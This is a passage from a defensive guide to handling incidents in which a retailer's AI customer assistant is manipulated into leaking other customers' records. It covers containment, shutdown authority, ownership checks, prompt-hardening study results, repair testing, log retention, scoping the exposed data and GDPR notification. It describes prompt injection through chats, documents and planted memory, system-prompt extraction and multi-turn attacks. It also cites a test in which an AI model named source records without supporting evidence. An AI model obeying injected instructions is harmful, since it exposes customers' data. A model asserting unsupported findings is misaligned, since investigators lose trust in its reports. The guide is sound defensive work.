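1. **Copy the evidence that containment would destroy.** Triage should already have saved the logs and the system prompt. That leaves the assistant's stored memory, the open sessions, the search index and the list of unused reset links. A team that clears a poisoned memory before copying it loses the evidence too, as RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026), a consultancy's guide, points out. But copying takes time, and at Meta's average of 460 accounts a day, an hour's delay would have meant about 19 more victims. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment, but turning off a lookup tool deletes nothing. If the copy will take more than a few minutes, the engineer should turn the tool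 off first.

2. **Cut the assistant's access to customer data.** The engineer should do this at the database or the service account, not just in the chat window. Microsoft's *Create AI Incident Response Playbooks in Sentinel* gives revoking the agent's own credentials as an example. A test lookup from the website, the app and any other channel should then fail. Meanwhile, customers can't check their orders by chat.

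3. **End the attacker's sessions and block linked accounts.** A block tells the attacker that someone has noticed, and the attacker may switch to an account the team doesn't know about. Once the data is out of reach, that matters much less. The team should also cancel reset links and log strangers out of stolen accounts. Some blocked customers will be innocent, so a temporary suspension is better than a permanent ban. In the Coalition's sample playbook for prompt injection, the software suspends the session and a person reviews its history.

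4. **Revoke every credential that the prompt or the tools contained.** The earlier steps don't stop anyone from using a leaked key, so if the logs show that one has leaked, this step should come first. The cost is that other software using the same key will stop working. Saul (2025), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, warns that the keys and service accounts created for AI systems are often missing from companies' inventories, so nobody knows which part of the business will fail. (He runs the team at Amazon's cloud business that helps customers with security incidents.)

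5. **Stop outgoing links, images and messages.** The assistant may still have customer data in its memory or in open conversations, and emails may be waiting to go out. Customers will lose useful links, such as the one to the returns form. The company can allow a short list of its own pages, as long as none of them accepts and stores data from strangers.

6. **Move customers to staff or fixed menus.** This comes last because it doesn't stop any loss. A fixed menu, where the customer picks from a list, has no model to manipulate but can handle only common requests. Staff can deal with the rest, but they are slower and an attacker can try to deceive them too. They need to know what the attacker has been asking for.

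Each emergency measure should have an end date, or it may stay in place for months. The US standards institute NIST distinguishes emergency workarounds that last hours, temporary ones that last up to two weeks, and permanent solutions in the third revision of its general guide to incident response, SP 800-61 (Nelson, Rekhi et al., 2025, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*). A ban on all links should last only hours. The lookup tool should stay off until the team has repaired and tested it.

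### Containment for different kinds of assistant

The Coalition for Secure AI gives different containment steps for each kind of system. Most customer assistants combine several kinds, so a team will usually need more than one row of this table.

| Kind of assistant | The Coalition's containment steps | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | Check inputs, lower the temperature, filter content | Some harmless messages get refused |
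| With memory | Reset the memory, isolate sessions, delete conversation history | Customers have to explain their problem again |
| With retrieval | Quarantine the data source, check what the search returns | Answers become less specific |
| Agent with tools | Disable tools, strengthen authorisation, check that each tool has only the rights it needs | Order lookups and account changes stop |
| Agent with retrieval | Combine these steps and secure the connections between parts | Several of these effects together |

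The steps for a plain model are the weakest. Input checks and filters miss some attacks, and lowering the temperature can make a leak more likely. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. At temperature T, an option with probability p at temperature 1 gets a weight of p^(1/T), and the model then scales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose a reply depends on one choice between refusing and leaking. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares both probabilities before scaling, so a 10% chance of a leak falls to about 1%, but a 60% chance rises to 69%. Lowering the temperature therefore helps only if the model already refuses most of the time.

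For prompt injection, the Coalition's response also depends on where the instructions came from. If a user typed them, the software suspends the session. If they were in a retrieved document, the software filters the document or ranks it lower. If they were in the agent's own configuration, the team takes the agent offline. For documents, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, advises blocking the source so that the assistant can't retrieve it again. That is safer, because a document that ranks lower can still turn up in answer to an unusual question.

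The Coalition's framework provides the kind of step-by-step instructions that Nelson and colleagues mostly removed from NIST's SP 800-61, because technical details now change too often for a single publication to stay current. They organised the new edition around six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The Coalition maps its advice to these functions, but its detailed workflow still follows the 2012 edition, which put containment, removal of the cause and recovery into one phase.

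The newer model suits these incidents better because it lets recovery begin during the response. One engineer can start writing the missing ownership check while others are still blocking accounts.

### Why rewriting the system prompt is not containment

The lookup tool can still read every customer's orders after developers add a line to the system prompt forbidding what the attacker just did. The line takes a minute to add and may well make the assistant refuse the next attempt, but the model may not follow it. About half of the leaking applications that Yang and colleagues examined already had an instruction against leaking.

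Adding a line to the system prompt also gives the team false confidence. An engineer who tries the attack once and sees a refusal can't tell whether the new line worked or the model happened to answer differently. If the attacker planted an instruction in the assistant's memory, rewriting the prompt doesn't remove it.

The Coalition for Secure AI lists system prompt updates under eradication, the stage when the team removes the cause. If the cause is a missing permission check, a new prompt can only supplement the fix. A better prompt can reduce the number of attempts that reach the tool, which is useful once the team has closed off the data.

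### Disabling one tool or the whole assistant

The team can disable one of the assistant's tools, cut off its access to all customer data or switch it off entirely. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, of which 4,000 are general questions, 3,000 need the order lookup and 3,000 need other customer data. If staff spend six minutes on each conversation they take over, disabling the lookup adds 300 hours of work a day, cutting off all customer data adds 600 and switching off the assistant adds 1,000. Few companies have that many spare staff, so customers will wait or give up.

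Cutting off the assistant's access to all customer data is a better default than disabling one tool. Early in an incident, the team seldom knows whether every exposed record came through the same tool, and a second tool may have the same fault. The team can restore the other tools one at a time as it checks them. Disabling one tool is the right choice when the logs show that every exposed record came through it.

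The team has good reason to switch everything off if it cannot confirm that the data is out of reach, if the assistant is passing an attacker's instructions to other customers, as in the phishing demonstration at Bunq, or if the system prompt contains personal data that the model keeps revealing. RockCyber treats shutdown as a legitimate option but warns that using it by default turns every AI incident into an outage.

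The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises choosing reversible measures, and suggests switching a misused agent to read-only tools. This would stop password resets and changes of address, but not the theft of customer records, because a thief only needs to read them.

A sudden shutdown can also do damage. Saul describes companies that stopped an agent and corrupted data in other systems, and says that improvised containment can cause more harm than the attacker. If a shop's assistant is stopped after it issues a refund through the payment system but before it records the refund, the customer might later get a second one. The engineer should block new tool calls, let harmless calls that are already running finish, and list any that stopped halfway.

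### Blocking at once or watching first

Watching an attacker can reveal linked accounts, the method of attack and the data the attacker wants. Nelson and colleagues accept that a team has to weigh this against recovering quickly. They mention redirecting the attacker to a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, but warn that the delay can be dangerous because the attacker may gain further access. They tell teams to consult the legal department first.

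When real records are leaking, the team should cut off the data at once. If an attacker is taking 40 records an hour, watching for two more hours exposes another 80. The team can still find many of the linked accounts by comparing the confirmed attack session with sessions already in its logs.

Watching the attacker makes more sense once they can no longer reach real customer data. The software can redirect their lookups to fake customer records and leave the suspect accounts open for a while. Any account that later uses one of the fake email addresses or order numbers is probably part of the campaign. However, the attacker may notice the change, especially if they look up their own order.

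Most companies will not have such a sandbox ready, and building one during an incident takes engineers away from the repair. A company without one should block the accounts. Where a company has one, the incident lead should set a time limit, perhaps two hours, and end the exercise early if any real record appears.

### Who may switch the assistant off

In the Coalition for Secure AI's role matrix, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline and an AI engineer carries it out. The engineer consults the legal team, and the communications team is kept informed. Nelson and colleagues note that senior leaders may have the authority to shut down critical services, and advise writing down which roles can disconnect or shut down a system.

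Both arrangements can be too slow on a Sunday night. RockCyber's warning is that a containment step without prior authority is "a meeting, not a control". Saul recommends agreeing on the options in advance, with the business cost of each and the person who can accept that cost. For a customer assistant, a workable division would be:

- The engineer on call can disable any tool that reads or changes customer data, and tells the incident lead afterwards.
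- The incident lead can switch off the whole assistant.
- A senior executive has to approve keeping customer data available against the incident lead's advice.
- The incident lead and the owner of the assistant must both agree before customer data becomes available again.

These rules make it easier to switch the assistant off than to switch it back on because an unnecessary shutdown interrupts service for some hours, whereas the company can't take back a stolen record. Lawyers should hear about a shutdown quickly, but waiting for their advice before disabling a tool that is leaking data is hard to justify.

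Software can take the smaller steps automatically, such as ending a session as soon as a tool returns a record belonging to someone other than the verified customer. If it was a false alarm, one customer has to start again. Switching off the entire assistant automatically is riskier because an attacker could trigger the alarm on purpose to cause an outage.

If a supplier runs the assistant, the contract should say who can switch it off and how quickly. The company should test the supplier's emergency number before an attack happens.

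### Checking permission outside the model

The main repair is to have ordinary software check every request for customer data against the logged-in customer. For an order lookup, it works like this:

1. The customer logs in, and the server stores their customer number in a place that the model cannot change.
2. The model issues a tool call that contains only an order number.
3. The software adds the customer number from the login and searches for an order that matches both numbers.
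4. If it finds none, it gives the same answer whether the order belongs to someone else or doesn't exist. Otherwise an attacker could learn which order numbers are real.
5. The software logs the failed lookup.

An attacker who fully controls the model can still make it request any order number, but will receive only their own orders. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also recommends that an assistant be able to access only what its user may see. IBM's *Securing Generative AI Solutions* describes a component that matches an agent's rights to the user's identity and role.

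The check belongs in the order service, so that it also covers the app, the email assistant and any route added later. Meta blamed its Instagram breach on a separate code path, the kind of gap that appears when each route has its own check. For some actions, the developer can remove the risky choice, for example by having a password reset tool always use the address on file instead of accepting one from the chat.

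This repair depends on the login, so it doesn't help if the attacker has stolen the customer's password, or if two systems read the same email address differently, as in De Ceukelaire's tests. When a customer orders without an account, the order number alone is weak proof of identity. The company can also ask for a code sent to the email address on the order, and limit the number of guesses.

Each tool should have only the rights it needs, a principle known as **least privilege**. A delivery tool needs the order's status and expected date, but probably not the customer's phone number or payment details. If the ownership check fails, the attacker then gets much less. The drawback is that there are more tools to maintain, and the assistant has to pass some questions to staff.

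**Limits on records.** A limit on records per session is a second line of defence, but it is weak on its own because an attacker can open many sessions from several accounts. With ten accounts, 20 sessions a day on each and a limit of five records per session, an attacker can take 1,000 records a day. The company therefore also needs a limit per account and an alarm on the total across all accounts. If the lookup tool normally returns at most 400 records an hour, a cut-off at 600 caps the loss at 600 an hour, even if nobody has linked the attacker's accounts to one another. Customers who manage orders for a whole office will need a higher limit.

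Prompts should not contain secrets such as keys. The software that runs a tool call can store the key, and the model needs only the tool's name. The team should make this change before it issues replacement keys, or the new keys may leak in the same way.

### What prompt-hardening defences can add

Prompt-hardening defences are meant to make the system prompt harder to extract. In a June 2026 study, Yang and colleagues compared several of them on three small open models, using 50 system prompts, 200 attack messages per model and about 5,000 ordinary questions. A language model scored, from 1 to 10, how much of the system prompt each reply revealed and how useful the answers to ordinary questions were.

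| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy instruction only | 4.7 to 6.1 | 6.6 to 7.6 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.5 to 5.9 | 4.0 to 5.6 |
| PromptObfuscation (two models) | 1.1 | 4.3 to 5.3 |
| SysVec | 1.1 to 2.0 | 4.0 to 4.4 |
| AREA | 1.4 to 2.1 | 6.3 to 7.1 |

PromptKeeper replaces replies that look like leaks. It assumes that harmless replies are all about equally likely, but the likelihood of replies to realistic prompts varies widely, so it also replaces many good answers. Yang and colleagues found that on one model it leaked nearly as much as the plain instruction. In tests by Nayan and colleagues, it let the entire prompt through in 3% of cases or fewer. The two results aren't directly comparable because Yang and colleagues also counted partial and paraphrased leaks.

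PromptObfuscation and SysVec protect the prompt best because they replace its text with learned numbers that should make the model behave the same way. These numbers are learned from a limited set of examples and can miss complicated rules. When Yang and colleagues tried PromptObfuscation on three working agents, it preserved the behaviour of one with a simple persona but damaged that of one with many rules and one with retrieval. Customer assistants are usually more like the latter two.

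AREA keeps the prompt's text and adds learned numbers after the secrecy instruction to draw the model's attention back to it. It offered the best balance in these tests and took about nine minutes to prepare for each prompt, compared with 30 to 39 for PromptObfuscation. But a company has to repeat the preparation whenever it changes the prompt, and the full version needs access to the model's internal workings, which a company that rents a model over the internet normally doesn't have. Yang and colleagues converted the numbers into ordinary text for their three agents, and leakage still fell substantially.

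Yang and colleagues also tested AREA against an attacking model that rewrote its messages over many rounds. In the hardest version, they picked the most successful messages by comparing the replies with the real prompt, which a real attacker couldn't do. After 90 rounds, the similarity in meaning between the replies and the prompt reached about 0.67 out of 1, about as high as with a secrecy instruction alone in the main test, although most of the leaks were paraphrases. They call AREA a mitigation and not a complete solution.

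None of these defences can replace access control, because they protect the prompt without changing what the tools are allowed to do. A lookup tool without an ownership check would still return another customer's order. A company with a valuable prompt may want to add AREA or a similar defence after repairing the tools.

### Testing the repair

The team needs a test copy of the assistant with the same model, settings and tools, but with fake customer records. The team should first run the original attack against the old, vulnerable version. If the attack fails there, the copy differs from the live system in some important way, and if the attack also fails on the repaired version, that would not show that the repair works.

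One failed replay isn't enough to confirm the fix, because a model can answer the same message differently each time. Microsoft contrasts this with traditional incidents, where the same input produces the same fault and a single test is enough. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. A team that sees no success in n attempts can be 95% confident that p is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n for large n.

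| Replays without a success | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even after 300 clean replays, an attack could still work once in a hundred attempts, and an automated attacker can make a thousand. The team should therefore test the permission check separately from the model. An engineer logs in as one fake customer, calls each tool directly and requests another fake customer's record. The request should fail every time on every channel. Because the check is ordinary software, a few well-chosen cases are much stronger evidence than hundreds of chats.

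The test of the whole assistant should also count it as a failure if a tool returns a record that the customer has no right to see, or if such data appears in a reply, link or email. If neither happens, the assistant passes, even if it sounds cooperative instead of refusing.

Testers should try variants of the attack, because the attacker won't repeat the same messages. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends trying to reproduce the original attack, along with penetration tests and red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker. For a customer assistant, the testers should change the language, the claimed role and the order of the questions. They should also split the attack across accounts, move it from chat to email and write the same email address in different forms. A fixed script works poorly for a multi-turn attack, because the next message may make no sense if the assistant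 answers differently. A human tester or an AI agent that adapts to each reply gives a more realistic result.

### Restarting in stages

Nelson and colleagues advise removing the root cause before returning a system to production, restoring essential services in the right order, and confirming with the system's owner that each one works. A customer assistant's least dangerous functions should return first.

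| Stage | What the assistant can do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer general questions, without customer data | The permission check passes on every channel |
| 2 | Look up orders for 5% of logged-in customers | No record reaches the wrong person, and testers' attacks fail |
| 3 | Look up orders for all logged-in customers | The same result over at least a week |
| 4 | Change addresses and reset passwords | Continued monitoring |

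A second stage without incidents proves little by itself. If the assistant normally receives 20 attack messages a day, 5% of customers would send about one a day. The testers should therefore keep attacking the live system during this stage, using company accounts.

The repaired check can also help detect attacks, since every lookup it refuses is either a mistake, such as a mistyped order number, or an attempt to see another customer's data. A few refusals from one account mean little, but refusals for 20 consecutive order numbers need immediate attention. The team has to watch for this in the application's own logs because, as the Cloud Security Alliance points out, a chatbot revealing another user's data looks the same as any other successful request in network monitoring tools.

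During the restart, the software should automatically cut off access to customer data if any record reaches the wrong person. The team can return to normal alert thresholds once the last stage has run for a few weeks without a fault. The Coalition recommends reviewing the incident within one to two weeks of resolving it, while people still remember why they made each decision.

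## Working out whose data was taken

Scoping can begin while engineers are still repairing the assistant. It depends on the records the software saved during the attack, because asking the assistant the same questions again may produce different answers.

### What the software must have logged

Most of these fields come from lists by the Coalition for Secure AI and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre.

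| Logged field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Time | When did the exposure start and stop? |
| Identity of the user | Who was asking, and whose records were they entitled to see? |
| Session identifier | Which messages, tool calls and replies belong together? |
| Full prompt, meaning everything the model received | What personal data did the model have at each turn? |
| Full reply, as the software delivered it | What could the attacker read? |
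| Versions of the system prompt and model | Which rules applied, and is a leaked prompt genuine? |
| Retrieved documents | Which documents could have supplied the reply? |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | What did the assistant request, and whose records came back? |
| Delivery channel | Did data also leave by email, link or upload? |
| Changes to permissions and settings | When did the faulty access become possible? |

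The tool log needs to record both the arguments and the results of each call. A search for a surname may have returned one customer or fifty, and if the log shows only that the lookup succeeded, the team can't tell whose records were returned. The results should include each record's identifier and the fields returned, because customers will want to know whether the attacker saw their phone number or just their name.

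Many companies will find that their logs don't contain the text of conversations. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a widely used set of logging rules, makes recording prompts, replies and system instructions opt-in, and warns that messages are likely to contain personal data. A log that follows the defaults can show that a conversation took place, which model answered and how many tokens it used, but not what anyone wrote.

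The logs also have to be protected from the assistant itself. If its service account can write to them, an attacker who steers the assistant may be able to change them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises companies that deploy AI agents to protect their logs and make tampering evident. Draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, suggest copying all logs to a central server, possibly with signed or time-stamped entries. According to Inside Privacy, the board was thinking of ransomware, but a central copy would also help after a prompt injection.

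### Why a replay cannot replace the saved replies

If a team has only the attacker's messages, sending them again may not reproduce the assistant's original replies. Models often give different answers to the same input, even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a test that sent each prompt ten times to two of Anthropic's models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical answers 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 58.5%.

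The differences build up over a conversation, since each reply becomes part of the next input. If each reply independently had a 98.5% chance of matching, all 20 replies in a conversation would match 74% of the time. If each had a 58.5% chance, all 20 would match about once in 45,000 conversations.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes much of this variation to how suppliers batch requests. A different batch size can change the order of the arithmetic and so the rounding. The resulting slight shift in the model's scores can change which of two almost equally likely tokens it chooses. Suppliers also change their systems without announcing it, which is one reason *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends archiving raw outputs.

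A company that runs its own model has a better chance of reproducing the assistant's replies by replaying the attack. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) cites studies in which local models gave repeatable results once researchers controlled the batch size, settings and random seed. But customers' orders and addresses will have changed since the attack, so the assistant's tools would return different data. A replay can show that the assistant could reveal a record, but not that it did so during the attack.

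### The privacy cost of full logs

The logs used to work out whose data was taken are a second collection of customer data. Keeping them can conflict with data-protection law in the EU and the UK, under which a company should keep no more personal data than it needs, and for no longer than it needs it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the conflict intrinsic, because a complete log contains the personal data the agent retrieved and so becomes a valuable target itself.

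Published advice conflicts on how much of a conversation to log. The Coalition for Secure AI considers it essential to preserve the model's raw output. A Microsoft blog post advises against logging complete replies, or full prompts that contain personal data, and suggests keeping the first 80 characters of a prompt and a hash. GitLab's *LLM logging* tells the company's developers not to log sensitive user data without proper authorisation.

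OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a catalogue of testable requirements for AI systems. *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, a partly Japanese version of a draft from March 2026, requires companies to log details such as time, user and session, and to leave out message text by default. They may store full text only when they detect a security event, or with the user's explicit consent and a documented legal basis. Requirement 12.1.1 of version 1.0, the current stable release, requires logs with "session context and AI-specific telemetry", as quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026).

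Saving text only after an alert works badly for a multi-turn attack, because the text that would identify the victims is gone by the time someone notices. The software discards the early messages because they look harmless, and an attacker who exploits a missing ownership check may never trigger an alert.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre offers hashes and redaction as compromises, but these also have limits. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and changing one character of the text changes the hash completely. The team can use a hash to confirm that the text in a customer's screenshot exactly matches a logged reply, but cannot recover an unknown reply from it. Redaction removes the names and addresses that the team is trying to find. Replacing each name with a customer number would hide the name from casual readers and still let the team identify the person.

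A reasonable compromise is to keep two logs for different periods. The first lists every record access, with the time, the session, the verified customer, the identifiers of the records returned and the names of their fields. It contains no message text, so the company can justify keeping it for longer, perhaps a year. The second holds the full prompts and replies, encrypted, for perhaps 90 days, and staff can open it only for an incident. The first log is still personal data, but a thief would learn far less from it than from the second.

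### When the attack is older than the logs

The number of days without evidence is

days from first exposure to discovery + days until someone stops the automatic deletion − days of retention,

or zero if that is negative. If a company discovers an attack after 44 days, as Meta did with the Instagram breach, and keeps its logs for 30 days, the first 14 days are unknown. If nobody stops the deletion for another five days, 19 days are unknown. The team should therefore suspend deletion at the first serious alert, without waiting to confirm a breach.

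Log retention is commonly set to 30 days. That is the default for all tables in Microsoft's log service for Azure AI and Copilot Studio, but Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* calls it insufficient for most security investigations. Sixty days would cover a 44-day attack but miss the first day of a 61-day one. The Instagram exposure lasted 61 days if it began in March. Ninety days would cover both, although one breach is weak evidence for choosing a retention period.

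Article 19(1) of the EU's AI Act requires the logs of high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months, unless data-protection law provides otherwise. An ordinary retail AI assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, so for most retailers six months is a benchmark for the access log rather than a legal duty.

### What model and chatbot suppliers keep

Suppliers may have copies of text that the company has deleted or never saved. What they keep depends on the product and its settings. These were the main arrangements in November 2026.

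| Service | What it keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, logs for detecting abuse | May include prompts and replies | Up to 30 days by default |
| OpenAI, Responses interface | Stored responses | 30 days by default |
| OpenAI, Conversations interface | Whole conversations | Until the customer deletes them |
| OpenAI with zero data retention | No prompts or replies on eligible services | None |
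| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and later Fable and Mythos models | Prompts and replies | At least 30 days by default |
| Anthropic, other Claude models | No conversation content by default | None, with exceptions |
| Anthropic, content that its safety systems flag | Prompts and replies | Up to two years |

OpenAI notes that outside tool servers follow their own retention policies, so a company may have to ask their operators separately. Anthropic's *API and data retention* makes exceptions for features that need storage, such as managed agents, whose transcripts remain until the customer deletes them. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the standard rule as deletion within 30 days. Data may be deleted sooner, so a company using an older Claude model shouldn't count on finding a copy.

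Most of these periods are no longer than 30 days, so a supplier's logs will seldom fill the 14-day gap. Records of the oldest sessions will probably survive only if the service stores conversations until someone deletes them, or if a safety flag caused them to be kept longer. An attacker who openly asks for forbidden things may therefore leave a longer-lasting record than one who politely requests another customer's order.

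OpenAI and Anthropic have disagreed about data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that it needs 30 days of data to detect attacks that span several requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced a system meant to detect such patterns without OpenAI keeping the content. The system requires storage that the customer controls. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a similar option, which is being introduced in phases. A company using either may find the data it needs in its own cloud account.

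A gateway, the software that passes requests from the application to the model, may hold another copy. Cloudflare's *Logging* explains that its gateway logs requests by default and that each log can include the prompt and the reply. If the developer switches off storage of the text, Cloudflare keeps only details such as the model, token count and duration.

The team should first export everything its own accounts can reach and stop any script that deletes it. It should then ask each supplier in writing to preserve the rest, giving the account or project, the period with its time zone, and the request identifiers from the team's own log. The contract determines whom to ask. Anthropic is the data processor for its own interface, but the cloud provider is the processor for Claude on Amazon Bedrock and for the Google-managed version. Suppliers keep abuse logs for their own enforcement, so the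 company may not get them unless its contract provides for access.

A model supplier's copy contains what the model received and generated, so it does not show which rows the company's software removed before calling the model, or whether a filter changed the reply afterwards. If another firm runs the chatbot, that firm is more likely to have the tool log and the text shown on the customer's screen.

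### Three degrees of exposure

A tool can fetch data that the attacker never sees. The team should record how far each piece of data travelled:

- **Fetched by a tool.** The database returned the record to the company's software. The software may have discarded part of it, for instance by passing on only the first ten results of a search.
- **Placed before the model.** The record was in the model's input, so the model could have included it in a reply. It usually stays there for the rest of the session.
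- **Shown to the attacker.** The data appeared in a delivered reply, or in an email, link or file that the attacker could open.

Fields of one record can be exposed to different degrees. A reply might give a customer's name and town while the phone number stays in the model's input. The list of people therefore needs a column for each type of data.

Data also counts as shown if the assistant merely confirms it, for example by agreeing that a customer has an unpaid order.

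### Reconstructing what the attacker saw

1. **Collect the sessions.** The team starts with the confirmed attack and adds the linked sessions from triage, whether they share an attacker or only the same fault.

2. **List every record fetched.** Each entry needs the session, the time, the customer number and the fields. The team can leave out records that the person in the chat was entitled to see. If the attacker was using a stolen account, its real owner is also a victim and stays on the list.

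3. **Match the records to the replies.** The search has to cover the rest of the session, because a record fetched at the third message can come out at the thirteenth. Email addresses and order numbers make the best search terms, because they usually survive translation. The team then checks the other delivery channels.

4. **Remove invented records.** The team extends the triage check to every displayed row, and includes accounts that customers have since deleted. A row that matches a real customer but no logged lookup stays in, because the log may be missing a tool call. A row with a real email address and an invented street also stays in, for the email address.

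5. **Remove duplicates.** Customer numbers are safer for this than names, because two people can share a name. One person may have several accounts, and a gift order can contain data about both the buyer and the recipient. When the team merges two rows, it should keep every field that either of them exposed.

A program should do the matching wherever it can. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well two AI models could reconstruct an agent's actions from its logs, using 64 cases from a simulated bank. For one question, the models had to identify which earlier record the agent had cited as the source of a value, such as an account number. The agent cited records by short labels such as "in-3", and only a separate table showed which record each label meant.

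Without that table, the logs were not enough to answer the question in 28 of the cases. Claude Sonnet named a record anyway in 26 of them. Of those guesses, 22 happened to be right, which makes the problem harder to notice. Adding the table increased the number of answers supported by the evidence for both models. An ordinary program given the same material applied the matching rules correctly.

These were narrow questions about exact text, so the error rates may not carry over to a retailer's logs. The software should still save the link between each tool call, the record identifiers it returned and the reply that followed, which takes little work and means nobody has to infer the link later. An AI model can still help with paraphrased replies, as long as a person checks each match against the log.

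The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can target AI tools used in investigations, and these logs contain text that an attacker wrote to manipulate a model. Any AI tool used to analyze them should run in an isolated environment without access to customer data beyond the logs.

### A retailer's count

Suppose an invented retailer has complete logs for every attack session. The assistant's tools fetched 4,600 customer rows, and its replies displayed 3,900.

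| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove displayed rows that match no real record | 3,900 − 150 | 3,750 rows |
| Remove repeats of people already counted | 3,750 − 300 | 3,450 people |
| Find the fetched rows that no reply displayed | 4,600 − 3,750 | 850 rows |

The model invented 150 of the 3,900 displayed rows, so 3,750 came from the 4,600 rows that the tools fetched. That leaves 850 undisplayed rows, assuming that each of the 300 repeats came from a separate lookup. If the model instead repeated rows it already had, there would be 1,150 undisplayed rows.

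The 150 unmatched rows are worth checking by hand. If the matching program missed a real customer, perhaps because the model misspelled an email address, that person would not be told about the breach.

The 3,450 people are those whose data the attacker saw. The retailer should put the other 850 rows on a separate list and treat them as possibly exposed until it has checked three things:

- whether any of the data left by email, link, image or upload;
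- whether the chat window's software sent the full tool results to the attacker's browser, where someone could read them without seeing them in the chat;
- whether any reply confirmed or summarised something from those rows.

If all three checks are clean and the logs are complete, the retailer can conclude that the attacker caused the lookups but did not receive the data. Those rows then stay out of the count of people whose data the attacker obtained. The retailer should add any rows with missing evidence to the main list. If all 850 rows belonged to different people not yet on that list, the total would reach its upper limit of 4,300.

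The retailer should write down its reasoning in either case. According to JD Supra's summary of the European Data Protection Board's final guidelines, a company must document a breach whatever its risk assessment concludes, and the authority can ask for a copy. A note that 850 rows "were not displayed" would not be enough without the checks and the logs they were based on.

### What to assume where logs are missing

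An incomplete log should widen the list of people who may be affected.

| Missing evidence | Starting assumption |
|---|---|
| The delivered replies | The attacker saw every record placed before the model in that session |
| The tool results, although the arguments survive | The tool returned every record that matched the arguments |
| All session logs for a period | The attacker may have obtained any record that the faulty tool could reach |

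The team can narrow these assumptions with other evidence. If the search arguments are still available, it can rerun the search on a database backup from that date, since a database, unlike a model, gives the same result for the same search. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends database query logs and web server logs. The database log may show which records the assistant's service account read, but the team will have to separate the attacker's lookups from those of ordinary customers.

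A log that records the size of replies and tool results, but not their text, can still set an upper limit on how many customers' data the attacker could have obtained, though it can't identify those customers. If displaying one customer's name, email address and order number takes at least 25 tokens, a reply of 500 tokens can show no more than 20 customers. A tool result of 20,000 bytes can contain at most 100 rows if each takes at least 200 bytes.

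Extrapolation has the same weakness. If an attacker took 100 people's records a day during the 30 logged days, the same rate would add 1,400 people over the 14 unlogged days. The true number could be much lower if the attacker was still experimenting, or higher if the company had weaker limits at the time. The figure may help a regulator judge the scale of the breach if the company labels it as an estimate, but the company can't use it to tell any customer whether their data was taken.

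## Notification duties in the European Union and the United Kingdom

In both the EU and the UK, a company whose assistant has given out customers' data normally has 72 hours to report the breach to a data-protection authority. The period starts when the company becomes aware of the breach, usually well before it has finished counting the people affected. The rules come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, and from the UK's version of it.

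### What counts as a personal data breach

Under Article 4(12) of the GDPR, a personal data breach is a breach of security that destroys, loses or alters personal data, or lets someone see or receive it without authorisation. A manipulated chatbot showing personal records to a stranger fits this definition, because the company's security failed to protect the records from unauthorised access, as it was required to do.

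A personal data breach can happen without anyone breaking into a server, and even when the model and its tools run exactly as designed. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) guidance, *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), counts both outside attacks and internal processing that breaks security principles as security incidents. It also covers accidents, such as when a customer mistypes an order number and sees a stranger's address.

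The EDPB sorts breaches by whether they affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data, and one incident can affect all three. An attacker who reads a customer's order history breaches confidentiality. The Instagram attackers also changed passwords and locked owners out, so a report of disclosure alone would have left out much of the harm.

A leaked system prompt is usually not a personal data breach, because a text about refund rules and tone of voice contains no personal data. It can become one in these cases:

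- The prompt names people, such as the developer or a member of staff who handles complaints.
- The prompt includes sample conversations that a developer copied from real chats.
- The software adds the logged-in customer's details to the prompt, and the person in the chat is using a stolen account.
- The prompt contains a working key to a system that holds personal data. The leak doesn't prove that anyone used the key, but if the logs can't rule it out, the company should assess it as a possible breach.

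If the model invented an address for a real customer, the company may have broken the GDPR's separate rule on accuracy, but no record has leaked.

### When the 72 hours begin

Article 33 requires the company to notify the authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware. According to the EDPB, a company is aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. Before that, the company may investigate for a short period to establish whether there was a breach. The EDPB sets no number of hours for this investigation, but expects the company to start as soon as possible and, in most cases, to finish soon after the first alert.

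How much checking is reasonable depends on the signal. The last column below is a cautious reading of the guidelines, which don't discuss chatbots.

| First signal | What the company can check | When awareness probably begins |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier flags extraction attempts | Whether any reply or tool call exposed personal data | When the logs show that one did |
| A customer sends a screenshot of a stranger's order | Whether the order is real | After a database lookup, within hours at most |
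| The logs show a stranger's record in a delivered reply | Very little | When an analyst reads the entry |
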